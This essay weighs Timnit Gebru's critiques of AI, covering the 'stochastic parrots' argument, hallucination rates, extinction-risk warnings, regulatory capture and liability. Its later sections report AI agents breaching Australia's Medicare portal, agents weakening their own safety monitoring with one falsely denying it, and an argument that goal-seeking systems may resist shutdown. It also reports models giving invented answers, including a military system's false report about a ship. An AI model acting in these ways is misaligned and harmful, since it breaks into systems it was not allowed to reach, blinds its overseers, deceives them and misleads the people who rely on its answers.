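"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". It calls this a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper argues that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model sees only the forms in training. When people read, they automatically imagine somebody who meant something by the words. They do the same with a model's output, so on this view they supply the meaning they find there.

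Fluent text is dangerous because it hides mistakes. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. If the translation had been clumsier, someone might have checked it against the original.

Goldberg did not dispute the metaphor, but wrote that small models were stochastic parrots as well. Later critics have found its meaning hard to establish, and the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complains that people use the phrase for several arguments at once, so that refuting one does not refute the others. There are at least three such arguments: that a model means nothing by what it writes, that it can only rearrange its training text, and that nobody should rely on its output.

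Gebru and her co-authors no longer defend quite the same claim. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell has written that complete "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots, but that the phrase helps counter the habit of treating AI as human. In a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) said that models "only mimic language use, without understanding", and that they had almost no appropriate uses. Gebru told The Paper in October 2026 that developers had added many fancy things to models like GPT-3, but that these were still stochastic parrots underneath.

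### After the proofs

AI has since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved with AI.

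This refutes the idea that the systems can only rearrange what they have read, at least in any interesting sense. Nobody had written the answers down for a model to copy. Luck doesn't explain them either, so "haphazardly" is the wrong word for the process that found them. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force (trying one candidate after another).

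Bender and colleagues said that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form. A defender of the paper could reply that mathematics may be such a task, since a computer can check a proof by following rules about symbols, and that the model therefore proved the theorem without meaning anything by it. That may be true, and no theorem the model proves could refute it. But most people who hear a system called a parrot take that as a reason to expect little of it, and it no longer is one if manipulating form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

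Mitchell's distinction is therefore easier to defend than Gebru's position. Developers now train models to reach correct answers as well as to predict text, and often let them use other software and check their own work. Gebru can fairly say that these systems still contain a text predictor, but that doesn't mean they have only a text predictor's abilities. She also told The Paper that she gives no credence to claims from people who have left the AI companies unless they publish their data and code and let other academics test them. That is a reasonable demand of someone who says that a model understands, or that it improves itself, but anyone who can do the calculation can check a counterexample in algebra without the data or code.

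None of this weakens her claims about bias. Mathematical skill is no evidence of how a system treats people, and a system that can prove a theorem can still score a résumé lower because the applicant is a Black man.

### How often the models guess

Gebru's argument about reliability also holds up, though in a weaker form than she gives it. She spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems" to Democracy Now! in October 2026. She told The Paper that nobody can count on a chatbot's answer, even when it happens to be true, because of the way the underlying model is built.

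Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures something close to this. It asks models factual questions and, among those they don't answer correctly, counts how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a month earlier, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

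The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first would answer about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and decline to answer 12. At 4%, the second would answer about one wrongly and decline to answer 29. The real models differ in how many questions they answer correctly, so the rates alone cannot show which is more accurate overall.

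Even one of the strongest models available clearly still makes fluent errors. Gebru blames the basic design, but all four systems are built around large language models, and the fifteenfold gap between them suggests that much depends on what developers train a model to do when it lacks the answer.

Her own example is of people acting on a made-up answer. The Paper's interviewer described American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. A US patrol crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that the report was wrong and that AI had written it. Gebru said that two countries had nearly gone to war over a chatbot's invention, which somewhat overstates the interviewer's account. Her conclusion was more measured. She holds the company responsible if it sold the system for a job it could not do, and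 the users responsible if they acted on intelligence they had not verified. She says such systems should stay out of military decisions until somebody has tested them thoroughly.

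## Does talk of human extinction distract from the harms AI does now?

Gebru blames the false report about the merchant ship on a company and its users, and she also holds people responsible when she discusses warnings that AI may wipe out humanity. In The Guardian (2023), she objected that such warnings shift the blame. If the system itself is the danger, its makers can say, "It's not me that's the problem. It's the tool." Gebru answers that they are the problem, because they are building something with certain characteristics for profit. She also called the talk "extremely distracting" and said it draws attention away from harms that need action now.

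Either complaint could be right without the other. Extinction warnings might give companies an excuse without changing what anyone else worries about. Or they might bring the companies under closer scrutiny while people stopped discussing discrimination and bad working conditions.

### How her view developed

Gebru held this position before ChatGPT was released. After counting the Black people at the 2016 conference, she wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about machines taking over the world, but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community". Advances in AI could not refute this concern, because it is about the people in the field.

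In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose four listed authors replied within days. Axbom (2023) quotes their warning against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and their view that the builders of AI are accountable, not the artifacts. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wanted regulators to concentrate on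 transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

The reply was right about the letter's tone but a little unfair to its politics. In the text that appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories do worry about "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. They also insist that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to Gebru's own complaint that the people AI affects have no say in it. (Elon Musk, a tech leader by any definition, was among those who signed.)

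A one-sentence statement published eight days after the Guardian interview ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it (Goudarzi, 2023).

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on where such ideas come from. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, they had coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements while Torres was editing a series on eugenics. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and to minds very unlike ours. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists use evidence to do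 as much good as possible. Longtermists think our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the goal back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their view, the movement has kept some of the eugenicists' prejudices and uses the language of safety to evade accountability. Independently of this history, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but that nobody knows how to test one that is supposed to do everything.

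The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the term "TESCREAL" describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that AI will greatly affect the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a single ideology, although an effective altruist can fear AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who believes AI might kill everybody within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever they think about the distant future.

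Brennan is mostly answering Torres's other essays and says little about the engineering point, which is still somewhat persuasive. But the reply about facts is good. A parent can object to extinction within a child's lifetime without any theory about trillions of unborn people, and a warning may be true even if it grew out of disreputable ideas.

In 2026, Gebru also told Democracy Now! that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, Amodei, Musk and other executives had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026).

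In November she told Duran that the warnings carried a "coded message" that there will be utopia if the good guys control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected this with the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and the defense contracts they want.

Her own evidence makes marketing a weak explanation for talk of extinction. She recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. That was long before he had a chatbot to sell. She also says that the companies were stepping up such talk as share sales approached, and that they now use it as an excuse not to hold the sales. Marketing doesn't explain much if it accounts for both holding a share sale and postponing it. She doesn't claim that they are all lying, and she agreed with Duran that these men want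 to save the world.

### What happens to people's attention

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a debate confined to apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. Researchers can test whether extinction stories distract ordinary readers from AI's current harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about immediate dangers such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines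 in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in subject matter. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also judged how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. Participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

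One result supported Gebru's view. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many, some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no drop in the third experiment, the largest.

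This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people forget about bias, but it can't show what years of such articles do. The main measures were also ratings, and a participant can rate every danger highly, while a foundation with one grant to award or a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaving open whether talk of extinction diverts funding and regulatory attention.

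The public may be hard to distract with talk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting mobilization, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside the extinction debate. That evidence is useful but not conclusive, because attention to bias could still have grown more slowly than it would have without the debate.

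Some people who fear extinction go further and argue that the two worries reinforce each other, as in the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. A letter to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026 shows how this can work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed it with the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which mostly campaign about nearer harms, also signed. The groups demanded binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, and asked Congress to let the states pass stricter laws of their own.

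But the letter also partly supports Gebru. Its signatories described standards for the most advanced models as the minimum they would accept. They wrote that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's use of chatbots "deserve Congress's attention", but did not include them in that minimum. Laws already in force have a similar emphasis. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This does not prove that legislators would otherwise have dealt with biased hiring software or data workers' pay, but Gebru's claim that talk of extinction distracts people looks more plausible for lawmakers than for newspaper readers.

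### Who answers for what nobody intended?

Gebru conflates two senses of "agency" in her complaint about blame. A system may take steps that no person chose for it, but who must answer for the result is a separate question. The law already separates the two for other dangerous things. In England and America, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the cage looked secure. The owner would be unlikely to avoid liability by saying "We don't know what it's going to do", the excuse Gebru attributes to the companies.

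The law doesn't treat software like a tiger, though, and a victim may have to show that the company was careless. The company could then reply that no careful developer would have foreseen what its system did. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would weaken that defense by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also put government evaluators inside the companies. It has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

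Others are trying to use existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit may fail, but it tries to hold these companies liable under existing laws, as Gebru wants. She says such warnings help companies escape blame, but they will also make it harder for the executives who gave them to claim in court that they didn't know their products were dangerous.

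### What the companies want from lawmakers

The evidence for regulatory capture is stronger than the evidence that warnings of extinction excuse anyone. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies do, so this is close to what Gebru describes. But many of the draft's critics were AI safety advocates, who would be unlikely to lead the opposition if fear of catastrophe were only a cover for the companies' interests.

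Companies also have more familiar arguments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analyzed 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of capture by the AI industry. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Birhane and her colleagues regard capture as an emergency, so they had no reason to play down extinction talk if it had been a leading excuse. Their sample is small and depends on what journalists chose to report, but it suggests that extinction talk, which Gebru sees as a means of capture, is an unusual one.

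Public Citizen's (2025) testimony to a House committee fits that pattern. It described a push "under the banner of 'innovation'" to override state AI laws and give developers broad immunity. Overriding state laws was still under discussion the following September, when Senate negotiators wanted to combine it with a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But by December, none of the three main bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. The industry has clearly tried to shape the rules, but it is not getting everything it wants.

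One of those bills, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Even if everyone who supported the bill were sincere, such a rule could put the small organizations Gebru admires at a disadvantage to large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests.

### The case for worrying about extinction

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes his warnings hard to explain as marketing. He set out his case with Yoshua Bengio and others in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals by themselves, and nobody knows how to ensure those goals are the ones people intended. A system with the wrong goal may have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. If it became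 capable enough, people might "irreversibly lose control" of it.

The word "irreversibly" matters most here. When a hiring program turns out to be biased, people can sue, fix it and compensate the applicants. No one could do that after an extinction, so people who fear it want precautions before there is proof. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, defends the rule it is named after, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million. The 5% is a guess, but even a hundredth of it would mean an expected loss of four million.

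Hinton and his co-authors also reject the choice Gebru thinks they force on people. They count worsening social injustice among AI's dangers and want developers to be legally accountable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

Gebru doesn't accept that she has to disprove any of this. She told Duran that when reporters ask how she knows "magical machine gods" don't exist, she answers that she is not the person to ask. In science, whoever makes a claim normally has to support it, but in safety the burden is normally on the builder, who has to show, for example, that a bridge will stand. Gebru follows the safety rule herself when she says the military should not rely on AI until somebody has tested it thoroughly. If she applied that rule to the most powerful models, she and Hinton would still disagree about how likely a disaster is, but perhaps much less about the companies' obligations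 to everyone else.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

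Hinton can cite these cases as small losses of control. The agents did things their makers had not intended and could not fully explain, and two interfered with the means of catching them. A more capable agent that behaved the same way would be more dangerous.

Gebru could cite these cases just as easily. People at OpenAI decided what the agents could reach and how closely to watch them, and three months passed before Australia's government heard about a breach of its health system. That breach was also a present harm to a public service. The ABC News headline about the monitoring cases, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), presents the software as the culprit, a habit of speech she has complained about since 2023.

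Both readings are correct, and they call for much the same response: limits on what agents can access, prompt reporting, and a company that pays for the damage. The breach doesn't show that AI will drive humanity extinct, since an agent that enters a badly guarded portal is far less capable than one that nobody can stop. But it does make it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction while treating data breaches as real.

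Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look for a position between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Unlike Gebru, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this ends in superintelligence, and they think how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's own abilities will. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. A health service that secures its portals and notices intruders quickly is safer whether the intruder is a criminal, a careless company's agent or something worse. Someone who shares Hinton's fear would reply that resilience takes years to build, and that a self-improving system might not allow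 that long.
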